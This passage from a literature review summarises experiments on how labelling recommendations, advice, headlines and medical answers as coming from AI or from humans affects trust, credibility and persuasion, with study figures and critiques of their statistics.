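Mazzù, Andria and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Humans vs. AI Recommendation on Consumer Reactions to Products*, drew a related distinction between search products, whose relevant qualities a buyer can learn before buying, and experience products, which the buyer has to use first. This differs from the divide between practical and sensory products. A mattress, for example, is an experience product because a buyer has to sleep on it, but few people buy one as an indulgence. In a pretest, 80 people sorted ten products into these categories, and the researchers picked a notebook computer as the search product and a virtual reality headset as the experience product.

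In the first experiment, 485 people from the United States and Britain saw a recommendation on a shop page modelled on a German electronics chain. The page attributed the recommendation to either an AI solution or industry experts. Participants rated on seven-point scales how transparent and credible the source was, and answered a single question about whether they would follow the recommendation. The average answer to that question was slightly higher for AI (4.44) than for the experts (4.19), with d = 0.20.

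The advantage came from the notebook. For this product the AI's perceived transparency was 4.83 and the experts' 4.30 (d = 0.49), while for the headset there was no significant difference. The researchers think transparency feeds credibility, which feeds the intention to follow. Their model allows a rough calculation. The AI label raised transparency for the notebook by 0.53 points, each point of transparency went with 0.70 points of credibility, and each point of credibility went with 0.37 points of intention:

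0.53 × 0.70 × 0.37 ≈ 0.14

So this chain accounts for about a seventh of a point on a seven-point scale. People also found the AI more transparent, which is odd because the page gave no information about how either source had reached its recommendation. They seem to have been rating an idea of AI as something that deals in specifications.

Mazzù and colleagues report p-values of .008 and .009 for the overall differences between the sources in this experiment, but the test statistics printed beside them correspond to p-values between about .03 and .05. The results still pass the usual threshold, but much more narrowly than the reported values suggest. The human experts scored higher on credibility when both products were taken together (4.91 against 4.72).

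In the second experiment, the researchers kept the AI the same but described the human recommender as a "Super Expert" with more than 30 years in the field, official certifications, numerous awards and the recognition of other experts. Among 247 new participants, intention to follow the recommendation was 5.04 for the Super Expert and 4.39 for the AI, so d went from 0.20 to −0.57. The AI's own score barely moved. Of the label studies, this one shows most clearly why the human benchmark matters, because changing only the description of the human turned algorithm appreciation into algorithm aversion. The Super Expert's lead in perceived transparency was clear for the headset but fell short of significance for the notebook (p = .076).

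The third experiment, with 293 people, reused the AI and Super Expert pages and added a combination of the two. Its averages followed a different pattern from the second experiment's.

| Intention to follow (1 to 7), both products | AI | Human | Human and AI together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, ordinary experts | 4.44 | 4.19 | not tested |
| Experiment 2, Super Expert | 4.39 | 5.04 | not tested |
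| Experiment 3, Super Expert | 5.64 | 5.19 | 5.24 |

In the third experiment, the AI scored higher than the Super Expert (d = 0.32). This was true even for the headset, where the Super Expert was expected to have the advantage: the AI scored 5.33 and the Super Expert 5.04. The AI's score was 1.25 points higher than in the second experiment, although both samples saw the same pages. That increase is nearly twice the gap between the sources in the second experiment. Participants in the third experiment were about five years younger on average, which may partly explain the increase. The result about the Super Expert depends on who takes part, so a reader who relies on the second experiment alone will be too confident in it.

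### Labels that credit a human and an AI together

Many shops would rather not choose between crediting a human and crediting a machine. If people prefer a human's recommendation for chocolate and a machine's for snow shovels, a caption crediting both might please everyone. It might also be true, as it is at clothing services where stylists choose from a shortlist that software has produced.

Longoni and Cian tested this with chocolate bars. They told participants that an AI had narrowed down the options and that a human chocolatier had made the final choice. For this sensory product the combination did as well as the human alone, so the resistance to AI disappeared. Longoni and Cian describe the AI in this arrangement as assisting a person and not replacing one, and on their evidence a company could let software do most of the selecting as long as a human signs off. (That only holds if the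 human does sign off. A caption about a chocolatier who never looks at the list would be a false source label.)

In the third experiment by Mazzù and colleagues, the combination of the Super Expert and AI did less well. For the notebook, intention to follow the recommendation was 5.90 with AI alone and 4.93 with the combination. The Super Expert alone scored 5.35, which was not significantly higher than the combination, although people found him more transparent and credible without the AI. For the headset, the three sources did not differ significantly.

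These results conflict less than they first seem to. Adding AI to a human recommender did no measurable harm for the chocolate and the headset, which buyers have to try. The harm appeared with the notebook, for which people already liked the machine's recommendation. Mazzù and colleagues suggest that buyers who can read the specifications themselves find it excessive to have both a human and an AI, and get confused about who contributed what. Their caption may have added to the confusion. It described the expert's career at length, then mentioned that the expert's insights "are associated with cutting-edge AI recommendation systems", which doesn't make clear what the AI did. By contrast, Longoni and Cian's participants knew exactly which part the AI had done and who had decided. Nobody has yet compared a clear and a vague division of labour for the same product, so this explanation remains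 a guess, but it would be easy to test.

More recent evidence suggests that the order of the names also matters. *Label Over Logic?* labelled some written comments "Human+AI" and others "AI+Human". Trust in the "Human+AI" comments was 0.30 points below trust in purely human ones, a difference that could be chance. Trust in the "AI+Human" comments was 0.63 points below, and hardly distinguishable from trust in comments labelled as AI alone. The labels still influenced participants who knew AI well and used it a lot. Participants were evaluating comments rather than buying products, but the data are from 2026 and make it hard to argue that familiarity with chatbots has by now made people indifferent to the source.

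### "Recommended by AI" on a news story

The stated source of a recommendation matters more for news than for films, because it can affect what people believe to be true. Policymakers in several countries were considering requiring disclosure of AI recommendations to fight fake news, so Ma, Huang and Dennis (2024), in *Unintended Consequences of Disclosing Recommendations by Artificial Intelligence versus Humans*, ran two randomised experiments on true and false social media posts.

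The label "recommended by AI" lowered belief in the true stories, while a recommendation from an expert raised it. Neither materially changed belief in the false stories. Recommendations from a friend had inconsistent effects on belief in the true stories and no effect on belief in the false ones.

The gap between how far people believe true stories and how far they believe false ones is what matters for fighting fake news. Suppose, with invented figures, that readers believe 60% of true stories and 30% of false ones. An AI label that cuts belief in true stories to 55% narrows the gap from 30 points to 25, and an expert label that raises it to 65% widens the gap to 35. In both cases readers still believe 30% of the false stories, so they are no better at spotting them. The AI label may leave belief in false stories unchanged because that belief is already low, though this wouldn't explain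 why the expert label didn't raise it.

The AI label was meant to make readers more careful, but it also weakened the link between believing a story and engaging with it. People are normally more likely to like, comment on or share a story they think is true. Under the AI label, engagement came to depend mainly on whether the story fit their existing opinions (confirmation bias).

Two of the theories explain these results poorly. Ma and colleagues found that the trustworthiness of the recommender explained only part of the effects, so source credibility is not enough on its own. Most people know that software arranges their social media feeds, so "recommended by AI" should give them no new information, and a reader who was only drawing inferences should have ignored it. Either fewer people make the connection than one would think, or the label reminded readers of a suspicion they don't usually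 think about.

### When the human also writes better

In all these experiments the researchers held the recommendation constant. Kunkel, Donkers and colleagues (2019) let it vary in *Let Me Explain*, and their results illustrate why that control matters. They wanted to know whether people trust personal sources more than a conventional recommender system, and whether the quality of the explanations accounts for the difference.

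The study recruited 93 people with Amazon Prime accounts so that everyone could watch the recommended films, which is rare in this field. Each participant first rated ten films. In the software condition, a recommender system suggested a film and explained the choice by pointing to its similarity with a film the person had rated. In the human condition, another participant looked at the ten ratings, chose a film and wrote an explanation of at most 250 characters. Everyone watched the suggested film, rated both the film and the explanation, and then repeated the process. The study took two weeks.

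People rated the human explanations higher than the software's. Some writers gave unremarkable reasons ("Because it's a good movie"), but others linked the film to several of the recipient's favourites, mentioned its soundtrack or admitted they were unsure. In 37% of cases the writers, like the software, relied on similarity, but they usually gave it more context. Higher explanation quality was associated with more trust in the source and higher perceived quality of the recommendation.

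Kunkel and colleagues found that people gave similar ratings to films recommended by humans and by software because two effects cancelled out. The software's films suited people better when explanation quality was held constant. The humans, however, gave better explanations for their choices.

Kunkel (2022), in *Mental Models, Explanations, Visualizations*, the dissertation that includes this study, gives an estimate of what the software lost. It asks how people would have rated the software's recommendations if its explanations had been as good as the humans', and subtracts the rating they did give:

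4.11 − 3.63 = 0.48

That is about half a star out of five, or 13%. The estimate assumes that nothing else influences both the explanation ratings and the film ratings, which is doubtful. People rated the explanation after watching the film, so someone who had enjoyed the evening may have rated both more generously. Kunkel and colleagues got the same results when they replaced the rating of the recommendation with the rating of the film, which they found hard to explain if people were judging the two separately.

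People may therefore trust a human recommender more only because the human wrote three good sentences and the machine produced a template. Participants in the human condition had also been recommenders themselves, and probably felt some sympathy for a fellow participant doing the same job. Templates were normal for software in 2019, but language models can now write a fluent explanation in any style, so the gap in writing that Kunkel and colleagues measured has mostly closed. To measure any remaining effect of the source, researchers have to vary label and style separately, as Kapadia and colleagues did with financial advice.

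### From a short session to everyday use

Label experiments make the label easier to notice than it would be in ordinary use. Mazzù and colleagues report that all their participants passed an attention check and could recall what they had seen, which few visitors to a real shop could do. In Oh and Park's video experiment, participants saw a picture of the human or machine editor, and a recorded voice told them who was preparing their list. Yet agreement that a human editor had made the recommendations averaged 4.16 out of 7, barely above the midpoint. A grey caption under a thumbnail will have less effect. But a label may matter more when people are choosing something they want, and Oh and Park's participants had two minutes to click on and watch videos from a list that took no account of their interests.

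Because of these differences, a d of 0.20 from a questionnaire can't be converted into a rise in sales. The researchers usually measured trust, attitude or intention, and respondents had no money at stake and nothing to gain from a good choice.

It is even harder to judge from a single session how long an effect lasts. A regular user sees hundreds of recommendations from the same source and finds out which ones were good, and that experience should matter more and more relative to the caption. In the Yale experiment on Oppenheimer and *Pravda*, the difference between the sources had disappeared after four weeks even without such feedback. Kunkel and colleagues ran the only experiment here that went back to the same people. Among the 44 who got their films from the software, willingness to follow its advice was lower after the second film than after the first (p = .039), with no comparable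 change in the human condition. The researchers made many such comparisons, so one result at that level could easily be chance. They suspect that people started with high hopes of the system and were disappointed by its explanations.

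## Experiments on taking advice from people and machines

Participants who rate a caption have nothing at stake. In advice-taking experiments, people have to act on what a person or a machine tells them, often for money, so the results come closer to showing how a source affects decisions.

### How the experiments work

Many of these experiments use a design that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. The participant, or judge, makes a first estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer, which often determines a bonus. Researchers calculate the weight of advice from these three answers. The first estimate lets them distinguish people who followed the adviser from people who already agreed.

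People tend to give too little weight to advice, whoever it comes from. As Logg and colleagues explain, someone who hears one randomly chosen person's estimate should generally go halfway towards it, but people usually go only 30% to 35% of the way, a weight of 0.30 to 0.35. A weight of 0.35 on a computer's advice therefore shows distrust of computers only if people give more weight to the same advice from a human.

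Other experiments replace the revision with a bet, in which participants choose whether their pay will depend on a person's forecasts or a machine's. The best-known paper on algorithm aversion used such bets.

### Losing confidence in a machine that errs

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to play an admissions officer at a business school. Participants forecast each real student's percentile rank among classmates from eight facts in the student's application, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model, which the instructions described as sophisticated, made forecasts from the same facts. Some participants first saw how accurate their own forecasts were for 15 students, some saw how accurate the model's were, some saw both, and the rest skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count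 for ten paid rounds, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Their average confidence in it was 2.49 out of 5, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen no results. Seeing their own results had much less effect on people's confidence in their own forecasts, even though their errors were larger than the model's. That confidence averaged 2.47, compared with 2.70 among people who had seen no results, and the difference could be chance. Across the five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even those people bet on the model less often than people who had not seen it perform, and the difference was clear in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

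Some of the lost confidence was reasonable. The model missed by about 23 percentile points on average, and someone who guessed 50 for every student would miss by about 25. Participants who had expected a sophisticated model learned that it was not very good. But they were wrong to bet on their own forecasts instead, which missed by about 27.

In two further studies, the model had a much larger advantage. Participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and the model was off by about four places on average, while participants were off by more than eight. The effect appeared again, though it was weaker in the first study. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the second, with 1,036 people, partly because similar earlier studies had given weaker results.

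Most people who were equally confident in both sources bet on the human, so confidence doesn't explain everything. People may also dislike handing over a decision completely. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

These studies show how people use a machine's track record after seeing it. None of them measures a messenger effect in the strict sense, because the human and the model gave different forecasts of different quality.

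### Giving more weight to an "algorithm"

Logg and colleagues gave people the same advice but varied its stated source. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds and guessed again. Half read that the estimate was the average guess of earlier participants, and half read that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. Both descriptions were true, because taking an average is a simple algorithm.

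People gave more weight to the algorithm in this task and in the ones that followed.

| Task | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on people |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight (202 participants) | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecasting a song's place in the charts (215) | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting how attractive and funny one person would find another (286) | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guessing a person's weight, with advice from one other participant (102) | 0.50 | 0.35 |

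The man in the photograph weighed 164 pounds. At the average weights given to advice in the first row, someone whose first guess was 140 would move to about 150 on the algorithm's advice and about 147 on other people's. The "algorithm" label made people more accurate here only because the advice happened to be nearly perfect, and the same label on bad advice would have made them less accurate.

The researchers also asked 119 academics, most of them reached through a mailing list for specialists in judgement and decision-making, to predict the result of the attraction task. The academics wrongly expected people to give more weight to the human advice, even though the field had studied the question for decades.

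### How both results can be right

The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake, and in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen no results also chose the model more often than the human. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers cite the 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, which it did not find. Seeing a machine err doesn't always put people off, either. In a 1999 study that Logg and colleagues describe, people who had seen an "expert system" make errors still agreed with it more than with a human.

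People's preference for a machine also depends on whether the alternative is another adviser or their own judgement. People overrate their own judgement, so they can prefer their own guess to a machine's advice and still prefer the machine to every other adviser. Logg and colleagues tested this with 403 people using the airline task, and found that the preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. The 2015 results fit this, since people bet on the model more readily against another participant than against themselves, although that comparison is between two separate studies.

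The human advice in Logg and colleagues' experiments came from ordinary participants, either one person or an average of many, so the experiments did not compare algorithms with experts such as doctors or film critics. The expertise of the person receiving the advice also mattered. National security professionals who make forecasts for a living gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

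*In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about evenly when simply asked to choose between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not.

Either result can occur with a recommender system. Someone who has used a streaming site for a few years has seen it make plenty of errors, and when they decide whether to take its suggestion or choose a film themselves, they are like Dietvorst and colleagues' participants. Someone on a new site who compares software picks with other viewers' favourites is closer to Logg and colleagues' participants.

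### Matters of fact and matters of taste

The type of task is another source of disagreement. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) compared people's trust in human experts and in algorithms across 26 tasks, and found that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) reuse these tasks in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*. The tasks range from those people consider most objective, such as estimating air traffic and piloting a plane, to recommending films and music at the subjective end. They report that people in the original study trusted the human more in 77% of the tasks (20 of 26). Because the humans were experts, this figure is weak evidence of how algorithms would have compared with ordinary people.

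This seems to conflict with the attraction task, in which people gave more weight to an algorithm on a very personal subject, but the participants were predicting somebody else's taste. Whether Julia would find a man funny is subjective for Julia, but for the person making the prediction it is a question with a numerical answer. A song's place in next week's chart is also a fact, though it depends on millions of people's tastes. Recommending a film to a user is different because it concerns the user's own taste.

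Yeomans and colleagues (2019) tested a recommender system that predicted which jokes people would find funny more accurately than their friends did, but people still preferred to rely on friends. Logg and colleagues think that trusting a close friend over an opaque algorithm can be reasonable in matters of taste. The joke experiment weakens that defence because the friends predicted less accurately, although people who had not seen the figures could not have known this.

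### Learning which recommender to trust

Users of a real recommender do get feedback, because they hear the song or watch the film. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) followed 30 people as they learned from such feedback. Before each ten-second excerpt, a music recommender predicted whether the listener would like it. The researchers already knew the answer from the listeners' earlier ratings, so they could make one recommender right 80% of the time, another 50% and another 20%, without telling the listeners which was which.

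Listeners trusted the 80% system most and the 20% system least. These differences appeared at the first trust rating, after ten songs, and did not change reliably after that. A recommender that was wrong one time in five kept its users' trust, a more encouraging result than that of the admissions experiment. The study did not include a human recommender, so it cannot show whether listeners would have forgiven a person more easily.

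The predictions also changed how much people liked the music. Listeners rated a song they liked 0.78 points lower on a nine-point scale when a system wrongly predicted they would dislike it than when it predicted correctly. A wrong "like" raised the rating of a disliked song by 0.55 points. In the main analysis, these shifts were no smaller for the inaccurate systems. In a song-by-song comparison, however, a "dislike" from the 80% system lowered ratings by 0.26 points more than one from the 20% system.

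Listeners trusted the 50% system more than the 20% system, even though the 50% system's predictions are worthless and anyone who reverses the 20% system's predictions learns as much as they would from the 80% system. Listeners seem to have taken trust to mean expecting a recommender to be right, which isn't the same as being able to learn from it.

### Sounding like an expert and being called one

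In the experiments by Logg and colleagues, the advice was just a number. Most advice comes in sentences, and the wording can suggest a source as strongly as a label can. Kapadia and colleagues separated the effects of wording and labels in a study of financial advice written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner or an online forum. Each of the 285 participants rated four pieces of advice. Of these participants, 100 saw correct labels, 92 saw no labels and 93 saw wrong ones.

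The researchers used GPT-5.3 Instant, an OpenAI model, to write the AI-style versions, then wrote the other two versions by hand to match the facts and the recommendation. Three readers who did not know the intended styles identified them correctly in 91.7% of their judgements. They also flagged possibly important extra information in five of the eight sets, mostly in the forum versions, whose style included anecdotes.

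The table gives the estimated effects in standard deviations. A plus sign means a higher rating, and an asterisk marks an effect that chance is unlikely to explain.

| Comparison | Clear, well reasoned and relevant | Seems harmful or misleading | Source seems knowledgeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert style against AI style | +0.33* | −0.25* | +0.14* |
| Forum style against AI style | +0.22* | −0.13* | −0.17* |
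| "AI" label against no label | +0.08 | −0.14 | +0.05 |
| Expert label against no label | +0.19* | −0.17 | +0.23* |
| Forum label against no label | +0.17 | −0.12 | +0.09 |

Style affected all three judgements. The labels mattered less, and their clearest effect was on perceived knowledge, which the expert label raised by 0.23, compared with 0.14 for expert style. The messenger effect between a human and a machine, measured as the difference between the expert and AI labels, was about 0.18 for knowledge. The AI label did not measurably lower the judgements compared with no label.

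Labels may still have a meaningful effect. The expert label raised overall quality by 0.25 and intended reliance by 0.21, about as much as expert style did when Kapadia and colleagues compared it with AI style (0.27 and 0.23). The label estimates are less certain because they mostly compare different groups of people, whereas every participant saw all three styles. A label effect of 0.17 could therefore be real and still not be statistically significant.

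Participants also ranked the three styles side by side for a new decision. Among those who saw no labels, 47.8% put the expert style first, 31.5% the forum style and 20.7% the AI style, so the expert style was the most popular even without its label. Only 7.0% of all participants said that the displayed source had influenced their ranking, but people are poor judges of what influences them, and the expert label did change their ratings in the main task.

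The study's two reports differ on whether a label's effect depends on the style of the text. In one analysis, AI-style text with an expert label scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on quality and on fit with the person's situation than the same text with no label, while ratings of expert-style text hardly changed with the label. But a formal test found no sign that the label's effect depended on style (p > .29 for every outcome). The 0.47 is one of many comparisons, so a business shouldn't count on a similar gain from falsely putting a planner's name on a chatbot's advice.

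Participants had no money at stake. Trust was the best predictor of whether they said they would follow the advice, but they answered both questions about the same text within about a minute, and someone in a generous mood would give high ratings on both.

### Preferring an adviser without following it

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested whether a preferred adviser changes what people do with real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, while others had no discussion. About 150 of the 572 people in the final sample served as the human advisers.

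People rated the AI 5.64 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the human advisers 4.35 (d = 0.92), and the gaps were about as large for how rational and how convincing they seemed. Yet average donations did not differ significantly between people who chatted with the AI (£25.80), people who chatted with a human (£28.30) and people who got no advice (£30.40).

The study found no reliable difference in donations between people who chatted with the AI and people who got no advice, but there could still be a sizeable one. The published figures imply that the AI chat could plausibly have lowered donations by as much as £10 or raised them by about £1. The researchers' analysis found the data only 2.4 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one, which is weak evidence. The evidence for no difference between the AI and the human adviser is stronger, with the data 5.2 times as likely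 if there was none.

The content changed along with the source, so the large gap in ratings is not a messenger effect. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, and the humans wrote 65. The AI more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its suggestions, and it endorsed the participant's plan in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for humans. A person who writes two lines about a charity they may never have heard of will seem less competent than a chatbot, however the two are labeled.

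The researchers told all participants truthfully whether they would be chatting with a human or an AI. Everyone in the AI group believed what they were told, but only 64% of those with a human adviser did. Excluding the participants who didn't believe it did not change the donation results or the main ratings.

There are two likely reasons why the better-liked adviser did not change donations. First, when the advisers named an amount, it was almost the same, £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for the humans. When asked the same question on its own, the model gave the charity all £97 in 20 out of 20 tries. Second, the AI mostly agreed with what people already planned. Someone who keeps to a plan that the adviser endorsed may be following the advice or ignoring it, and the donation is the same either way. A judge-advisor experiment avoids this problem by giving advice that differs from the participant's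 first estimate, so its results are better evidence of influence.

People in this experiment rated advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative, whether the adviser was human or AI. A designer may therefore learn little about a system's influence from good ratings, particularly if the system tends to agree with its users.

### Language models as readers of labels

Software increasingly reads recommendations for people, and labels describing the source can influence it too. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four language models yes-or-no questions along with the supposed answers of friends, human experts or other language models. When nine sources gave the same wrong answer to a reading question, the models followed experts 36.5% of the time and other language models 16.0%. The label "friends" had no more influence than "other language models", so the models were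 responding to expertise rather than to whether the source was human. Bo and colleagues found that in 2024 most of the models they tested rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms but then bet on the algorithm, even when its record was worse. When they repeated the tests in January 2026 with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4, the average gap in trust had almost vanished and the models mostly bet on whichever source had the better record.

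Source labels matter less to language models that can judge the content themselves. In *Label Over Logic?*, people rated the logic of fallacious comments at 3.35 out of 5 when the label named a human author and 2.53 when it named an AI, while three language models gave much the same ratings whatever the label. Those models could read the whole argument, whereas Bajaj and Tiganj's models saw only a "yes" or "no" from each source. With no reasons to assess, an expert's answer deserves more weight than a friend's.

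## Experiments that tell people a message or adviser is an AI

Most of the experiments so far compared messages attributed to a machine with messages attributed to a person. AI-identity disclosure means telling people that they are dealing with an AI or with AI-generated content. When a company has to make this disclosure, its users would usually see no source without it, so researchers measure the effect by comparing a labelled message with the same message unlabelled.

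The effect of telling people that a message or adviser is an AI depends on which outcome researchers measure. The label can make a text seem less accurate, or lower people's trust in whoever used the AI, without changing what anyone believes about the subject. The effect also depends on whether people read a fixed text or talk to a chatbot that can answer their objections.

### Labelled headlines and articles

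Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed 1,976 Americans 16 news headlines, half of them true. Each participant saw eight headlines by journalists and eight that ChatGPT had written for the same kind of story. Half the participants rated the headlines' accuracy, and the other half rated how likely they were to share them, both on six-point scales.

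The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered ratings of AI-written headlines by 0.17 points on average, and ratings of their accuracy by 0.21 points. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines, and similar for human-written headlines that the researchers deliberately mislabelled as AI-generated. Labelling a headline false lowered ratings by 0.56 points, so readers did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false". Without any labels, people rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the journalists' headlines, so the AI label roughly cancelled the advantage that ChatGPT's wording had given them.

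In a second experiment, with 3,003 Americans and Britons, Altay and Gilardi varied how they defined the label. It lowered ratings by 0.10 points when participants got no definition, and by 0.08 when they read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. It had no measurable effect when they read that AI had only polished a journalist's article, or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. Readers who get no explanation therefore seem to assume that no human was involved. If a newsroom uses AI only to polish articles but labels them "AI-generated" without explanation, their ratings may fall as much as if AI had written them entirely.

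Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found a similar penalty in a random sample of 3,861 British adults. A random sample is better evidence about the general public than the online panel volunteers used in most of this research. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence."

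The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale, but it did not measurably change support for basic income or worry about misinformation online.

Wang and colleagues also asked a random half of the participants to read a short explanation of generative AI and its growing use in newsrooms. The explanation weakened the penalty, although they had expected it to do the opposite. Their figures imply that perceived accuracy fell by about 0.24 points among people who had not read the explanation and 0.08 among people who had. When they ran the study in mid-2024, about half the public had heard little about generative AI. Some of the penalty may therefore have come from unfamiliarity, and the penalty could be smaller now.

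### The Replicant Effect

A label may do more damage when it marks out some items from others. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, describe an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues presented identical Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, as either human-written or AI-written. The AI attribution lowered trust only when people believed they were looking at a mixture of the two. Jakesch and colleagues call this the Replicant Effect. (Replicants are the androids in the film *Blade Runner*, who pass for human.)

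The finding makes sense if guests treat the label as evidence about the host. A guest may wonder why a host used AI when others wrote their own profiles, but learns nothing about a particular host from AI use if every host uses it. If this explanation is right, the penalty should be largest while only some people use AI, and should shrink as its use becomes universal.

News headlines show a similar pattern. As Altay and Gilardi report, Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues (2022) labelled human-written headlines as either human-written or AI-generated. The AI label reduced perceived accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when each reader saw only one kind of label, and by 3.63 points when readers saw both. A mixed set is not necessary for a penalty, though, since Wang and colleagues found one with a single article. (Their readers presumably knew that most news comes from journalists, so they may have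 supplied the comparison themselves.)

People also guess at the source when there is no label, and they guess poorly. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 readers with expertise in machine learning to judge research abstracts written by the original researchers, by a language model, or by researchers with a language model's edits. The readers could not reliably tell these apart, but their ratings depended on which they thought they were reading. Similarly, in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians guessed the source of psychological advice at about chance level and gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. In both studies, readers' opinions of a text may have shaped their guesses about its source, since a reader who finds a text dull may conclude that a machine wrote it.

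### Medical advice

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed people written answers to four patients' questions about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and reflux disease. They attributed the same answers to a human doctor, an AI, or a doctor and an AI together. In their first study, with 1,050 people, the AI label made the advice seem less reliable (d = −0.28) and less empathetic (d = −0.27), but no harder to understand.

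The joint label did no better than the AI label, with d = −0.29 for reliability and −0.26 for empathy. It was also the only accurate label, since ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a physician had edited and added to them. Giving a human the final say had removed people's resistance to AI recommendations for chocolate, but telling people that a doctor was involved did not improve ratings here.

The second study, with 1,230 Britons, had the same pattern of results and added two measures. People were less willing to follow the advice when they believed AI was involved (d of −0.31 or stronger). They could also save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice, and 19.3% did so under the doctor's label, 18.5% under the AI label and 22.9% under the joint label. These differences could all be due to chance. Saving a link may reflect curiosity more than trust, but it was the only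 measure of behavior, and the only measure besides comprehensibility on which the label made no detectable difference.

Participants were judging replies to somebody else's question and could not ask a follow-up. The content of the advice may also matter more than its label. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a preregistered experiment, people found advice from a licensed nurse more credible than the same kind of advice from an AI, but they cared more about whether the advice matched their intuitions, whichever source it came from. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, and strong arguments partly offset this.

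### Trust in people who admit to using AI

Disclosing AI use can also lower trust in whoever discloses it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people were asked how much they trusted professors, job applicants, analysts, designers, investment funds and others who either did or did not disclose that they had used AI. In every experiment, people trusted those who disclosed it less than those who did not. According to the University of Arizona's account of the work (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*), students' trust fell by 16% when a professor had used AI for grading, investors' trust fell by 18% when a firm's advertisements disclosed AI, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%.

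Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to legitimacy, the sense that someone is behaving as their role requires. This differs from algorithm aversion, since a student may think that software grades accurately and still feel that grading is the professor's job. The loss persisted when the discloser said that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had checked it. It was smaller but still present among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

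In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell further when a third party exposed a person's AI use than when the person admitted it. The results therefore do not imply that people are better off hiding their AI use. That depends on how likely they are to be exposed, which an experiment with a fixed scenario cannot show.

People also trust doctors less when told that they use AI. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports ratings of a portrayed physician by 1,276 adults. Average trustworthiness was 3.88 when there was no mention of AI, 3.66 when the physician used it for administration and 3.61 when the physician used it for treatment. Willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 with no mention of AI to 3.32 for administrative use and 3.15 for use in treatment. Using AI for paperwork lowered trust nearly as much as using it to decide on a treatment,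 even though paperwork has little to do with the quality of care.

People may also feel that someone who used AI put in less effort. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 Americans one of two very short stories, both written by an AI. Readers guessed that the story had taken 148 minutes to write when it was labelled as written by a human and 6 minutes when it was labelled as written by an AI. But their ratings of the story hardly differed (4.72 and 4.52 out of 7), though a sample of this size could have missed a small effect.

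### Persuasion by labelled messages

If labels make text seem less reliable, they might also make it less persuasive, but much of the earlier evidence did not test this directly. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI. In another, revealing AI authorship lowered the source's perceived competence but did not change people's intention to use the advice. People who call an argument unpersuasive may still have moved towards its conclusion, and measuring their attitudes before and after would show whether they had.

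Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested whether an AI label makes a message less persuasive. Each of 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers attributed the message to "an expert AI model" or a human policy expert, or gave no source. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The effect differed by 0.11 points between the AI label and no label, and the data make it unlikely that the AI label reduced the effect by more than about two points.

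In the unlabelled group, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. The label therefore gave most readers new information, but it made no difference to their views. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that people follow a source according to its credibility, unless readers thought the two experts equally credible.

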